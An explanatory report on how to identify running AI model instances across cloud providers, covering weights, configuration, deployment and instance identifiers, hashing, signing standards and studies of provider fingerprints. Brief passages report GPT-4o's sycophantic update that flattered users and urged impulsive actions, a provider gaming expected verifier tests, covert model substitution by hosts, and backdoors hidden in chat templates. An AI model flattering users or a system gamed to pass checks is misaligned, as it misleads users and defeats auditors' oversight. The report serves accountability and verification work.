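# Identifying AI model instances across cloud providers

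## What an AI model instance is, and who needs to identify one

Identifying an AI model instance means giving one running AI model a name that outsiders can use to refer to it, along with some evidence that the name is accurate. When a single company trains a model, runs it and answers for what it does, an outsider at least knows whom to ask. But several companies often share this work. A language model is a set of files that hold its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the files can copy them, train the model further, run it on machines rented from several cloud companies, and move it from one company to another. In general, no mark that an outsider could check stays with the model through those steps.

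Investigators need an identifier for a model instance to tie an incident to the system that caused it. Buyers and auditors need it to trace where a model or an output came from and what anyone has done to it since. A rule based on how much computation a model uses only works if a regulator can recognise the same model at several companies and add up the computation it uses at each.

Interest in the problem has grown with AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists "traceable identity" among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. It recommends identifiers partly so that someone can step in when an agent malfunctions, which is hard without knowing which agent it is.

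### Four meanings of "model"

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to book appointments. It starts with an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download, with 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The clinic then fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little further for the clinic's own task. Each parameter takes two bytes, so the fine-tuned weights come to 140 GB, which the clinic stores as 28 files of 5 GB. A cloud company, Provider A, runs the assistant at first, and the clinic later moves it to Provider B. The clinic mostly uses the assistant for short chats with patients, but also uses it for one agent that works for weeks and keeps a memory.

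A patient who turns up on the wrong day might ask which model made the booking, and the question has at least four answers.

One is the *model version*, a fixed set of weights. Any change to the weights makes a new version, so the clinic's fine-tuned model and the developer's original are different versions even if they sound alike. Copying the weights doesn't make a new version. *Gypscie* (2026), which describes a system for managing AI files across platforms, uses "model copy" for the same artifact on more than one platform. In that sense, the 28 files at Provider A and the same 28 files at Provider B are two copies of one version. Similarly, *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards for agents, says that two deployments of the same weights share one identity at the model level even if they behave differently.

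They can behave differently because of their *configuration*, everything besides the weights that shapes behaviour. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions the clinic puts before every conversation), the tools the assistant can use, any safety filters, the sampling settings that control how much its wording varies, the serving software and the hardware. If the clinic edits one line of the prompt so that the assistant may cancel appointments as well as make them, the risk rises even though the weights haven't changed. Otsuka and colleagues place most identity-related vulnerabilities at roughly this level, since an attacker can insert instructions into a prompt or abuse a tool without changing the model itself.

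A *deployment* is a configured copy of a model version that a cloud company makes available for use. The clinic has had two, one at each provider. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that records link the approved version to the specific deployment and include its time, place and relevant settings. A reviewer can then tell whether a disputed outcome came from a limited pilot, a partial rollout or the full service.

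Finally, an *instance* is one running use of a deployment, with its own history. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which proposed identifiers for instances, defines an instance by an initial user and a history of interaction, so two patients' chat sessions are separate instances. When a user has the system regenerate an answer, the paper counts the new branch as a new instance, because the two conversations can diverge from that point. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds the available tools and the memory to the definition, and compares an instance to a running program to which an operating system assigns a process number. A host may compute the answers of several instances together on one piece of hardware.

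Identifying individual instances matters because instances of one deployment can behave differently. A patient might trick one chat session into revealing other people's appointments while a thousand other sessions with the same weights and prompt work normally. Blaming the model version for that would be a mistake, or at least premature.

Philosophers have drawn up a similar list while asking what sort of thing a person talks to when using a language model. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that it is a virtual entity tied to a conversation thread, not the abstract model or the hardware. A conversation may pass through more than one model, for example when a system routes some questions to a slower reasoning model. Chalmers would count one individual throughout the conversation, whereas *Where is the Mind?* (2026) favours counting a separate one for each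 model. The same problem arises in practice, whether or not a booking assistant has a mind. If the clinic replaces the weights under its long-running agent in the third week and the agent keeps its memory, an investigator needs a rule for whether the old identifier still applies.

### Developer, operator, host and relying party

The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model, here the company that published the open weights. It may not know that the clinic exists. The *operator* is the organisation that uses an instance and is accountable for it, here the clinic. The *host* is the company whose machines run the model, first Provider A and then Provider B. A *relying party* is anyone who acts on an identifier, such as an auditor, a regulator, or a laboratory whose scheduling system accepts requests from the clinic's agent.

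In the literature, "deployer" can refer to more than one of these roles. Chan and colleagues use it for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, which is close to a host. In the Singapore document, deployers configure an agent for its setting, and cloud platforms are a separate group.

One company can fill several roles, as OpenAI and Google do when they run models that they trained themselves. In the clinic's case, different parties fill these roles, and each knows different things. The developer can vouch for the original weights but has never seen the fine-tuned ones. The clinic knows its own version and prompt, but only the host can see what the machines actually load. Casper and colleagues divide the duties similarly. In their scheme, model developers supply provenance and signal material changes such as fine-tuning, deployers manage the credentials, and cloud platforms provide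 the trusted environments to which those credentials are tied. The scheme makes sense, though it relies heavily on the cloud platform.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Most proposals for identifying models use the same few cryptographic tools. A *hash function* turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, the *digest*. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 256 bits whether the input is one word or a 5 GB file. The same input always gives the same digest, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a digest. The clinic can therefore compute a digest for each of its 28 files, and Provider B can recompute them to check that it received the right files. A *manifest* is a signed list of a model's files and their digests.

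Digests can show that two files match, but not who vouches for them. For that, the clinic needs a *digital signature*. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they publish. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a message, but anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the message has been altered since it was signed. So if the clinic signs its manifest, Provider B can tell that the holder of the clinic's private key approved exactly those 28 digests.

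That still assumes that Provider B knows which public key is the clinic's. A *certificate* is a third party's signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given name. For websites, a certificate authority checks who controls the site and then signs a certificate, which the visitor's browser verifies. The visitor still has to trust the certificate authority, which can be careless or compromised by an attack.

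An *identifier* is a string that refers to one thing, but by itself it proves nothing. The clinic's agent can put its identifier on every request it sends to the laboratory, but so can an impostor who has seen the string once. A *credential* is signed evidence, usually short-lived, that the holder may use the identifier. In a careful design, the credential also contains a public key, and the agent must sign a fresh random message with the matching private key, so a stolen copy of the credential is useless without that key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an issuer signs a claim, a holder keeps it, and a verifier checks it before allowing any action.

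Many existing documents describe models without serving as identifiers or credentials. A model card, in which a developer describes a model's training data, intended use and test results, is the closest thing most models have to an identity document. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card is a disclosure, with no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one the card describes.

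Permission is separate from both identification and authentication. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, poses separate questions about how an organisation should identify an agent, how the agent should authenticate itself, and what it may do. The laboratory could be certain that it is dealing with the clinic's agent and still refuse to let it cancel a blood test.

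### What identifiers do elsewhere

Chan and colleagues base their proposal on a comparison with identifiers that other industries have long used. An aircraft's tail number leads to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history, which a regulator or buyer can use to judge whether it is safe. Serial numbers let a manufacturer recall a faulty batch and help a court decide who is liable. A website's certificate assures visitors that the domain is authentic and helps set up an encrypted connection. Each of these identifies one particular thing, but it can also lead to facts about that thing's class, as when a fault in one Boeing 747 is relevant to the others.

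Their design for AI follows the same pattern. An ID contains an identifier for the instance and *attributes*, which may describe that instance (such as a past malfunction) or every instance of the system (such as a safety evaluation). The attributes can be in the ID itself or behind a link.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because instances are much easier to copy. A host can start a thousand of them from one set of weights. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that no one can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to hardware, which is a problem for a scheme whose purpose is to let instances move between clouds.

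Some mechanisms already in use seem like they might identify an AI model instance. Chan and colleagues discuss several, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds the IP address.

| Mechanism | What it picks out | Why it falls short for the clinic's agent |
|---|---|---|
| DOI, the permanent number of an article or dataset | A digital object | A relying party has no reliable way to check a claim that a given DOI belongs to this agent |
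| Watermark, a hidden pattern in an output | Content that an AI produced | It carries no information about the particular system, unless someone embeds an identifier in it |
| API token, a secret string that gives a program access to a service | A user or a device | It does not link the agent's activity at one service to its activity at another |
| User account | The account holder | It separates one user's activity from another's, but not two agents of the same clinic |
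| System card, a published description of a system | A system in general | It gives information about the system without identifying any instance |
| IP address | A point on the network | It can change, and several users can share it |

The DOI is probably the most instructive example of an identifier that fails. It is unique and permanent, which people usually want from an identifier, but it would not help the laboratory because any program could quote it.

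### The host controls the machine that reports

Customers of AI companies see model names, but a name can refer to a service whose underlying weights change. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine providers. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently leads to. The Chinese company DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 while moving the model behind it through several versions. It disclosed the upgrade to V2.5 in its changelog.

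Engineers who run models themselves have drawn the same distinction. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, treats the served name, IP address and port as identifying only the entry point, and identifies the model by a manifest stored with the weights. This rule is sound inside one organisation, but an outsider cannot open the directory that holds the manifest.

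*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the outsider's position with the formula r(i; c) = s, where i is the public name, c is the context of a request (its time, the user, the region, the type of account, the machines that serve it), and s is the system that answers, meaning its weights and configuration together. The same i can lead to a different s when c changes. An outsider never observes s and sees only the outputs, the public documentation and whatever metadata the provider supplies. An auditor who tested the clinic's assistant on Monday from one region therefore cannot directly know that a patient elsewhere reached the same system on Tuesday.

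Cloud companies have mature tools for identifying running software, such as SPIFFE, a standard for issuing short-lived credentials to running programs after checking certain properties of the process. These credentials authenticate the container, the sealed package in which a program runs, but not its contents. Ramil and colleagues also object that the credential shows which machine or container is running but not which weights. They describe an attacker who registers a valid identity, builds a good reputation and then quietly swaps the model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour with its record, and they leave out trusted hardware so that their scheme will work as widely as possible. The project that Booth and colleagues outline would start with agents inside enterprises, where the organisation has more control. It would leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, and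 the clinic's agent is external to the laboratory.

Chan and colleagues list four conditions for a relying party to trust an ID. The ID must arrive unaltered, come from its claimed author and belong to the instance in question, and the relying party must trust the author. Encryption in transit and signatures address alteration and false authorship, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each output would help to show that the ID belongs to the right instance. They leave trust in the author to other work, but this condition matters most for the clinic because, in their scheme, the author may well be the organisation that runs the model.

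Suppose the clinic's auditor asks Provider A to prove what it is running. Provider A's software reads the 28 files from disk, computes their digests and signs the list with a key for which Provider A holds a valid certificate. Every digest matches the clinic's manifest. But the processors handling patients' questions may hold a compressed version of the weights, which needs less memory and costs less to run, or a different model. Engineers call this *model substitution*. Checking the digests and signature would not reveal it, because the signature shows only that Provider A made the statement. Without hardware attestation, in which the machine signs a record of what it loaded, Provider A decides which files its software reads, which weights its processors use and what it reports to the auditor.

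## Deciding what the identifier refers to and when it must change

Even an honest host can leave outsiders unsure which system they reached, because a public name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. A scheme for identifying models therefore needs a rule for when a change is large enough to require a new identifier. People can't follow a system for long if its identifier changes with every small adjustment by the host, but they will miss the changes they most need to know about if it almost never changes.

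### Stable names and bound claims

In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis call the step from a name to a system a *resolution*. They write it as r(i; c) = s, where r is the resolution and the name i refers to the system s in the context c. If the name refers to no system, they write the result as ⊥.

A resolution r is *referentially stable* for an identifier i over a context C if r(i; c) is the same system for every observation c in C. The context can be a period, a jurisdiction, a group of users or a mixture of these. For example, the resolution of the name "booking-assistant" might be stable for the clinic's patients during one week in March but not over the whole year, or at Provider A but not across both providers.

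A claim about a system is *bound* if its identifier leads to something and is stable over the context in which people will rely on the claim. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*. Stability alone isn't enough, because a name that has always led nowhere is also stable. Suppose an auditor reports that the booking assistant never reveals other patients' appointments. The auditor is asserting both that some system passed the test and that patients who use the assistant reach that system. If the clinic has changed the model since, the first assertion may still be true, but nobody can use the name to find out which system passed.

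Not every name has to be stable. Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, offers three kinds of name. A commit hash is computed from the content itself, so it can never refer to anything else. A tag marks a release and should stay where it is, but someone can move it. A branch is supposed to move as programmers add work. Ristea and Mavroudis treat the degree of stability as a design choice. It seems reasonable for a scheme for naming models to offer both names that move and names that can't, as long as nobody ties a safety finding to one that moves.

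### A measurement of OpenAI's fingerprints

The most detailed identifier Ristea and Mavroudis found at any provider is OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a short string that comes with each response. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes it as an identifier for the current combination of weights, infrastructure and other options behind the answer. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API.

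Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these strings, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent requests in batches of 100, about two batches a day per name. They kept the prompt, the seed (a number that fixes the random choices in sampling) and the temperature constant, with the temperature at zero to minimize variation in the wording. All requests came from one account and one network address in the United States. Only the time varied on their side, so any variation in the field came from OpenAI's side.

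| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Four of the names carry a date, and OpenAI documents dated names as fixed versions. Even the most stable of them returned 37 different fingerprints in two months, although OpenAI had told developers in its 2023 guide to expect infrastructure updates "a few times a year". The fingerprint therefore can't serve as a stable reference. If an auditor had tied a finding about gpt-4.1 to its most common fingerprint, the finding would have covered about one request in fourteen.

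It's much less clear that the models behaved differently. OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the fingerprint, and the study counted fingerprints without comparing the answers that came with them. A new fingerprint might only reflect a different group of processors. The study defines a resolution as failing only when a name leads to *materially* different systems, so a count of fingerprints can't support its conclusion that none of the six names resolves stably enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Ristea and Mavroudis treat the same variation as noise that behavioural tests have to tolerate, which is probably the better interpretation.

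OpenAI's documentation is inconsistent about when the fingerprint changes. According to the 2023 guide, it changes whenever a developer changes the request parameters, but in the guide's example it stays the same after the developer lowers the temperature from 0.7 to 0 and adds a seed. Five requests with the same fingerprint, seed and prompt then produce four different texts. Microsoft, which also offers the feature, tells customers that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match. In a later guide, *Advanced usage*, OpenAI says only that outputs may differ when the fingerprint does. So neither a new fingerprint nor an unchanged one reliably shows whether the model's behaviour has changed.

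The fingerprint strings do carry some information. The names gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 shared 121 values, 94% of the dated name's total. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which lists gpt-4o as pointing to that version at the time. The May and November 2024 versions shared no values with any other name. Someone with a list of past fingerprints could perhaps tell these versions apart, but not what else had changed.

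### Changes in behaviour under an unchanged name

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) supplies some of the evidence on behaviour that the fingerprint study lacks. It reports measurements of a hosted model under a pinned checkpoint, a name that is supposed to lead to one saved set of weights. Over time, one component of the measured bias halved while a closely related one stayed exactly the same. A single overall score could have hidden the change completely. The paper attributes such drift to the serving layer and concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". An outsider can't rule out that the weights changed too, but either way, the measured behaviour changed while the name stayed the same.

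The best-documented example is GPT-4o in April 2025, because the provider described its changes. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. New training had rewarded the model for, among other things, answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

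So within six days the name "GPT-4o" referred to the old weights, the new weights, the new weights with a different prompt, and then the old weights again. During the releases, two users could presumably reach different versions at the same moment. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI told users that they were back on "an earlier version" but gave no identifier for that version or the withdrawn one. A user who had a harmful conversation that weekend could report little more than the model's name and the time.

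With separate identifiers for weights and configuration, the record would have shown a new version on Thursday, a new configuration on Sunday, and the old version identifier again from Monday. A researcher could then see that evaluations of the earlier weights were relevant again, but would still have to check whether the Sunday prompt had stayed in place. A counter that went up with each release would not have shown that the earlier weights were back.

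### Rules for sessions, branches and combinations

Chan and colleagues define an instance by its initial user and its history, so their identifier refers to a single conversation. The identifier has two parts, written system_identifier:instance_identifier. The first is the same for every instance of a system, and the second is unique to one instance. If the clinic's assistant were system 7f3 and a patient's chat were number 0021, the identifier would be 7f3:0021.

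Each conversation is treated as a separate instance because what happens in one conversation affects its later turns but normally has no effect on other conversations. The exceptions are instances that interact directly or change something they share, such as a bank account or the clinic's calendar. If an attacker hijacks one conversation and fills Tuesday with false bookings, this affects every other instance that reads the calendar.

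Chan and colleagues say a host can generate a new identifier whenever a user starts a new chat. They tentatively suggest keeping the old identifier when a user reloads a saved session, because earlier incidents and instructions still help to explain how the session behaves. A host that issues a new one instead should link it to the old one.

When a user regenerates an answer, this starts a new branch. Each branch gets its own identifier and links to the shared ancestor. The same applies when someone copies one user's conversation into a new session for another user.

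Software can also merge instances. Chan and colleagues imagine a program that takes two users' sessions, has the sessions debate a question and returns the outcome to both users. The combined instance needs a new identifier because the two originals can keep running, and the new identifier can link to theirs.

A fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier (the first part of the full identifier), with a link to the system it came from. More generally, the system identifier should change if the underlying model does, so ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 are different systems.

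These links make the exact boundaries less important. Chan and colleagues point out that one could also define a branch to include its shared past, since anyone who follows the links will find the same facts. But a host can record links only for events it can see. A patient can paste an old conversation into a new chat, and a user can run their own program that combines the answers of two hosted instances. These look like unrelated sessions to the host. It could search users' inputs for similarities, but Chan and colleagues think such invasive measures may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

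The two-part form also misses changes to the clinic's system prompt. Chan and colleagues define a system as a model plus the software that runs it, and treat the system prompt as only an attribute. The clinic could therefore edit the prompt to let the assistant cancel appointments without changing either part of the identifier. Chan and colleagues chose the form for its simplicity, and it may be good enough for a company that trains and hosts its own models. But the clinic's weights, prompt and host can all change independently, so it makes more sense to identify them separately.

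### Which changes need a new identifier

One option is to give each of four layers its own identifier: version, configuration, deployment and instance. The deployment identifier changes whenever the version, configuration or host changes. The instance identifier stays with a history of interaction and links to a dated list of the deployments on which the instance has run.

The table applies this to the most common events. Chan and colleagues' rules cover only systems and instances, so applying them to four layers is an inference, even where the table lists them as the basis.

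| Event | Version | Configuration | Deployment | Instance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient opens a new chat | Same | Same | Same | New | Chan and colleagues |
| A patient reloads a saved chat | Same | Same | Same | Same | Chan and colleagues, tentatively |
| A patient regenerates an answer | Same | Same | Same | New, linked to ancestor | Chan and colleagues |
| Software combines two instances | Same for each part | Same for each part | Same for each part | New, linked to both | Chan and colleagues |
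| The clinic fine-tunes the model | New, linked to original | Same | New, once a host serves it | No running instance affected yet | Version: Chan and colleagues; rest inferred |
| The clinic puts a new model under a running agent | New | Same, if nothing else changes | New | Same | Version: Chan and colleagues; rest inferred |
| A host quantises the weights | New, linked to original | Usually new | New | Same | Inferred |
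| The clinic edits the system prompt | Same | New | New | Same | Inferred |
| A host installs a new serving engine | Same | New | New | Same | Inferred |
| The clinic moves to a new host | Same | New, unless software and hardware match | New | Same, if its history moves too | Inferred |
| A host adds identical machines | Same | Same | Same | Same | Inferred |

These events can also happen together. If a patient reloads a chat from March after the clinic has changed the model, the instance identifier stays the same, but the list linked to it gains an entry.

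*Quantisation* means storing each parameter with fewer bits. At one byte per parameter instead of two, the clinic's 140 GB of weights shrink to 70 GB. This changes the weights' values, so the result is a new version, even though the host may treat it as the same model. Some engines quantise the weights only when loading them, which leaves the files on disk unchanged. The version identifier should still change, because a patient's answer depends on the weights in use.

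Some evidence suggests that quantisation and serving software deserve this attention. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, compared a model's outputs on a fixed set of prompts over time. In controlled tests, their system could detect changes in quantisation or serving software from the outputs alone. They also found substantial differences in stability between providers hosting the same model, and within single providers. This suggests the clinic should expect its move to Provider B to produce a new configuration, even if it copies the weights and prompt exactly.

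The hardest case in the table is probably the running agent that gets a new model. The clinic's agent has worked for three weeks, remembers its unfinished tasks and has made promises to the laboratory. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) treats it as the same agent throughout, because continuity lies in its identity, memory and code. On this view, the operator can replace the model, the surrounding software and the host, subject to a rule about who may authorise the successor. Under Chan and colleagues' rule, the system identifier has to change. The two positions are compatible if the agent and the system have separate identifiers. If the identifiers are joined in a single string, changing the first part changes the whole string, and the laboratory's software would no longer recognise the agent.

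An agent with new weights may not deserve the trust that the old one earned. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a test for this. An evaluator measures how much the agent's behaviour differs before and after the switch, and counts the difference as identity drift only if it is larger than the variation between independent runs of the same set-up. The test could help the laboratory decide whether to keep accepting the agent's requests. It seems a poor trigger for a new identifier, though, because the result depends on which behaviours the evaluator chooses to measure and isn't available until after the switch. The laboratory needs to know that this is the agent it dealt with before, and when its weights changed. Keeping the instance identifier and recording a new version provides both facts.

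### The booking assistant over four weeks

Suppose the clinic's fine-tuned weights are version V1, linked to the developer's original, V0. The long-running agent is instance N1.

- In week one it runs at Provider A with configuration C1. The combination is deployment D1.
- In week two the clinic edits the prompt so that the agent may cancel appointments. This makes configuration C2 and deployment D2.
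- In week three the clinic moves to Provider B, which uses different serving software and processors. The agent now runs on V1 with C3, as deployment D3.
- In week four Provider B quantises the weights and adjusts its serving settings to match. That gives version V2, configuration C4 and deployment D4.

The agent is N1 throughout. Suppose that in week five the laboratory complains about a blood test that the agent cancelled in week three. An investigator can use the list for N1 to trace the cancellation to D3, and so to V1 with C3, and then look for other wrong cancellations on D3. If they also appear on D2, the prompt is a likelier cause than Provider B's software. Wrong cancellations only on D4 would suggest that the quantised weights were the cause. With only the name "booking-assistant", the investigator could not sort the complaints in this way.

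Ristea and Mavroudis include retrieval components, the parts of a system that look up outside information, in the configuration. If that included the calendar's contents, every appointment a patient booked would require a new configuration identifier, which would be absurd. A workable rule is to count the lookup software and the sources the assistant may read as configuration, and to treat the contents of those sources at a given moment as part of the instance's history.

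### Too many identifiers or too few

A scheme that is too fine causes problems. If the assistant's identifier changed every hour, the clinic would go through 720 of them in a 30-day month. Ten complaints about the same fault would probably arrive under ten different identifiers, so each would look like an isolated event. An auditor's certificate would lapse within the hour. People would also learn to ignore changes, including the few that matter. Developers can hardly investigate each of 223 OpenAI fingerprint values, for example.

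A scheme that is too coarse fails as "GPT-4o" did, and regulators face the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Authorities therefore cannot easily tell whether a test of the current system applies to the one that caused the harm.

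Engineers already face this choice in serving software. The *fingerprint* page for vLLM, an open-source engine for running language models, documents how a server builds the string it returns with each answer. By default the string contains the software version, the way the host has split the model across processors, and eight characters of a hash that covers the model's identity, quantisation settings and several other options. A second mode leaves out the split, so its string, unlike the default one, stays the same if a host spreads the model over eight processors instead of four. The host can also substitute any text or omit the field, so outsiders have no reason to rely on it.

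The right level of detail for an identifier depends on the claim being made. Whether the developer trained the original model on medical records depends on V0 and the versions descended from it, whatever the prompt. Whether the assistant can cancel an appointment depends on its configuration. A promise to keep patient data in a certain country depends on the deployment, and a complaint about what the agent told one patient concerns a particular instance. A sensible rule, though an inferred one, is to tie each claim to the coarsest identifier that still fixes everything the claim depends on. Under this rule, a prompt edit means the cancellation feature must be tested again, but a finding about the developer's training data can still stand.

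Someone has to decide whether a change is material, and the clinic and its host both have a reason to call it minor if the alternative is paying for another audit. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a worse case, in which a provider tunes a new configuration to pass the tests it expects a verifier to run and then classifies it as the same system. The provider has less room to do this if the identifier must change whenever any item on an agreed list changes, however trivial the difference seems. An auditor can then sign a separate statement that C4 is equivalent to C3 for a stated purpose, such as refusing to reveal other patients' appointments. If the auditor is wrong, the clinic can stop relying on the statement without having to work out which configuration a shared name referred to.

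## Computing an identifier from weights and configuration

The easiest way to make an identifier change whenever the weights or configuration change is to compute it from them. The clinic then doesn't have to remember to issue a new one, and its two providers can each compute the identifier and compare results.

### Six steps for the booking assistant

1. Fix the files. The clinic chooses a file format and settles how to split the weights into 28 files, what to name them and in what order to list them. Two people who save the same weights differently will get different digests.
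2. Hash each file with SHA-256.
3. Write a manifest for the weights, with the name, size and digest of each of the 28 files. The digest of the manifest itself is a single string, which serves as the identifier for version V1.
4. Write a second manifest for the configuration. It contains digests of the system prompt, the tool definitions, the safety filters, the tokenizer (which splits text into pieces the model can process) and the chat template (which arranges a conversation into one text). It also lists the sampling settings, the serving software and the type of processor. The digest of this manifest identifies configuration C1.
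5. Write a short deployment record with both digests and the name of the host. Its digest identifies deployment D1.
6. Sign all three documents and publish them.

Someone has to assign the long-running agent N1's identifier rather than compute it, because an ongoing history of interaction isn't a fixed file that can be hashed.

The clinic may want to keep its system prompt secret and publish only the digests. But people can guess a short prompt, hash the guess and see whether the digests match. To prevent this, the clinic can add a long random string to the prompt before hashing it, and show the string and the prompt only to its auditor.

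At 1 GB per second, one processor core would need 140 seconds to hash the clinic's 140 GB. If 28 cores each hash one 5 GB file, they finish in about 5 seconds, as long as the storage can deliver 28 GB per second. Ordinary cloud disks are far slower. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) timed a 140 GB download to a server whose disk could handle about 0.13 GB per second. The download took 37 minutes, and hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing it afterwards added 53%, because the server had to read everything from the disk again. Provider B should therefore check the clinic's digests during the download.

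### Close copies with unrelated digests

A close copy of V1 may share only some of its file digests, or none.

| Copy of the clinic's model | Size | File digests that match V1's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy at Provider B | 140 GB | 28 of 28 |
| Copy with one weight changed | 140 GB | 27 of 28 |
| Same weights in another file format | About 140 GB | None |
| Weights quantised to 8 bits | About 70 GB | None |
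| Weights quantised to 4 bits | About 35 GB | None |

A single changed weight affects one file, so the other 27 digests still match and show that the two models are related. Fine-tuning usually changes weights in every file, which leaves no matches. Comparing the mismatched digests doesn't show how close the models are, because the SHA-256 digests of any two different files differ in about half of their 256 bits, however similar the files are.

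The copy in another format is still V1, because its weights have the same values. The clinic can sign a statement that both manifests describe V1, or it can hash each tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer) instead of each file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, compared models this way because the software they studied can write a local file path into the finished file, which changes the file's digest but not the weights. They also found that two releases of a conversion program produced identical tensors with different metadata. Tensor digests can still differ if a program rearranges the numbers inside a tensor.

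### Tools for signing and describing models

The Open Source Security Foundation's format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), is the closest existing tool to the six steps. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how a publisher lists files with their hashes, signs the whole list once, and stores the result in a separate file. The publisher can sign with its own key, with a certificate, or through Sigstore, a signing service that records signatures in a public log and removes the need to manage a private key. OMS accepts any kind of file, so the clinic could also use it for its prompt and tool definitions. At launch, the format did not yet cover facts such as the sources of training data.

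According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged software but leave out templates and metadata, which people often change later. This is risky because an attacker can hide a backdoor in a chat template without changing the weights.

NVIDIA marks signed models in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF has worked with Google's Kaggle on a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. Hosts have been slower to check the signatures. Kliukovkin reports that platforms still have to check them manually when they download a model, and has proposed an automatic check for KServe, an open-source platform for serving models. A valid signature also doesn't show that a version is current. An attacker who controlled Provider B's storage could replace V1 with an older model that the clinic had once signed, and that model would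 pass the signature check. Provider B would catch the swap if it also compared the files with V1's digest.

C2PA, a standard better known for tracing the origin of photos and videos, can also describe models. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the model's provider signs a manifest containing a hash of each file. The manifest can also list "ingredients", which for a fine-tuned model are the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, so the clinic's manifest could point to V0. The signature shows that the clinic named V0 as the base, but nobody has to check this claim. C2PA doesn't yet give guidance on systems that combine several models.

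A *bill of materials* is an inventory of the components in a piece of software, which helps buyers check whether a newly discovered fault affects them. The supplier writes it, usually in the SPDX or CycloneDX format. CycloneDX has a version for machine learning. A bill of materials can cover much more than the weights, including datasets and software, but it may not be signed. C2PA points out that SPDX 2.3 files carry no signature, so an attacker could alter both a file and the checksum listed for it.

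In May 2026, the G7's cybersecurity agencies published minimum elements for these inventories of AI systems. The elements are voluntary, according to SecurityWeek, and include component identifiers, hash values and the model's lineage, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). A separate 2026 update for software in general added the author's signature and component hashes, according to Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026).

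### Readable names

A SHA-256 digest takes 64 characters to write out, so people will want names too. *AI Identification* (2026), an article in the journal *Sustainability*, proposes an identifier with two parts. The part for machines starts with a digest of the weights W:

H = SHA-256(W)

The company then joins its own code to H and hashes the result:

AI-ID = SHA-256(company code ∥ H)

The symbol ∥ means concatenation. The human-readable part is a name such as US-0000000A-GPT-4O-20250613-3F7X-K9. It gives the country, the owner's number, the model family and version, the date, four characters derived from H, and two characters that help catch typing errors.

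The company code causes a problem when several companies use the same model. If Provider A and Provider B each registered the developer's original weights, V0 would have two unrelated AI-IDs. A regulator would have to compare H, which the proposed registry also stores, to recognise the model at both providers. The four characters in the readable name can help someone notice a mix-up, but they can't rule out a forgery. Even 36 possible characters in each position give only about 1.7 million combinations, so a forger could keep making tiny changes to a model until the characters matched.

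If software trusts a model's name alone, a forger may only need to take over that name. On Hugging Face, a public repository from which many developers download models, a model's name consists of its author's name and a title. When an author deletes their account, someone else can register the same author name and upload a different model under the old title.

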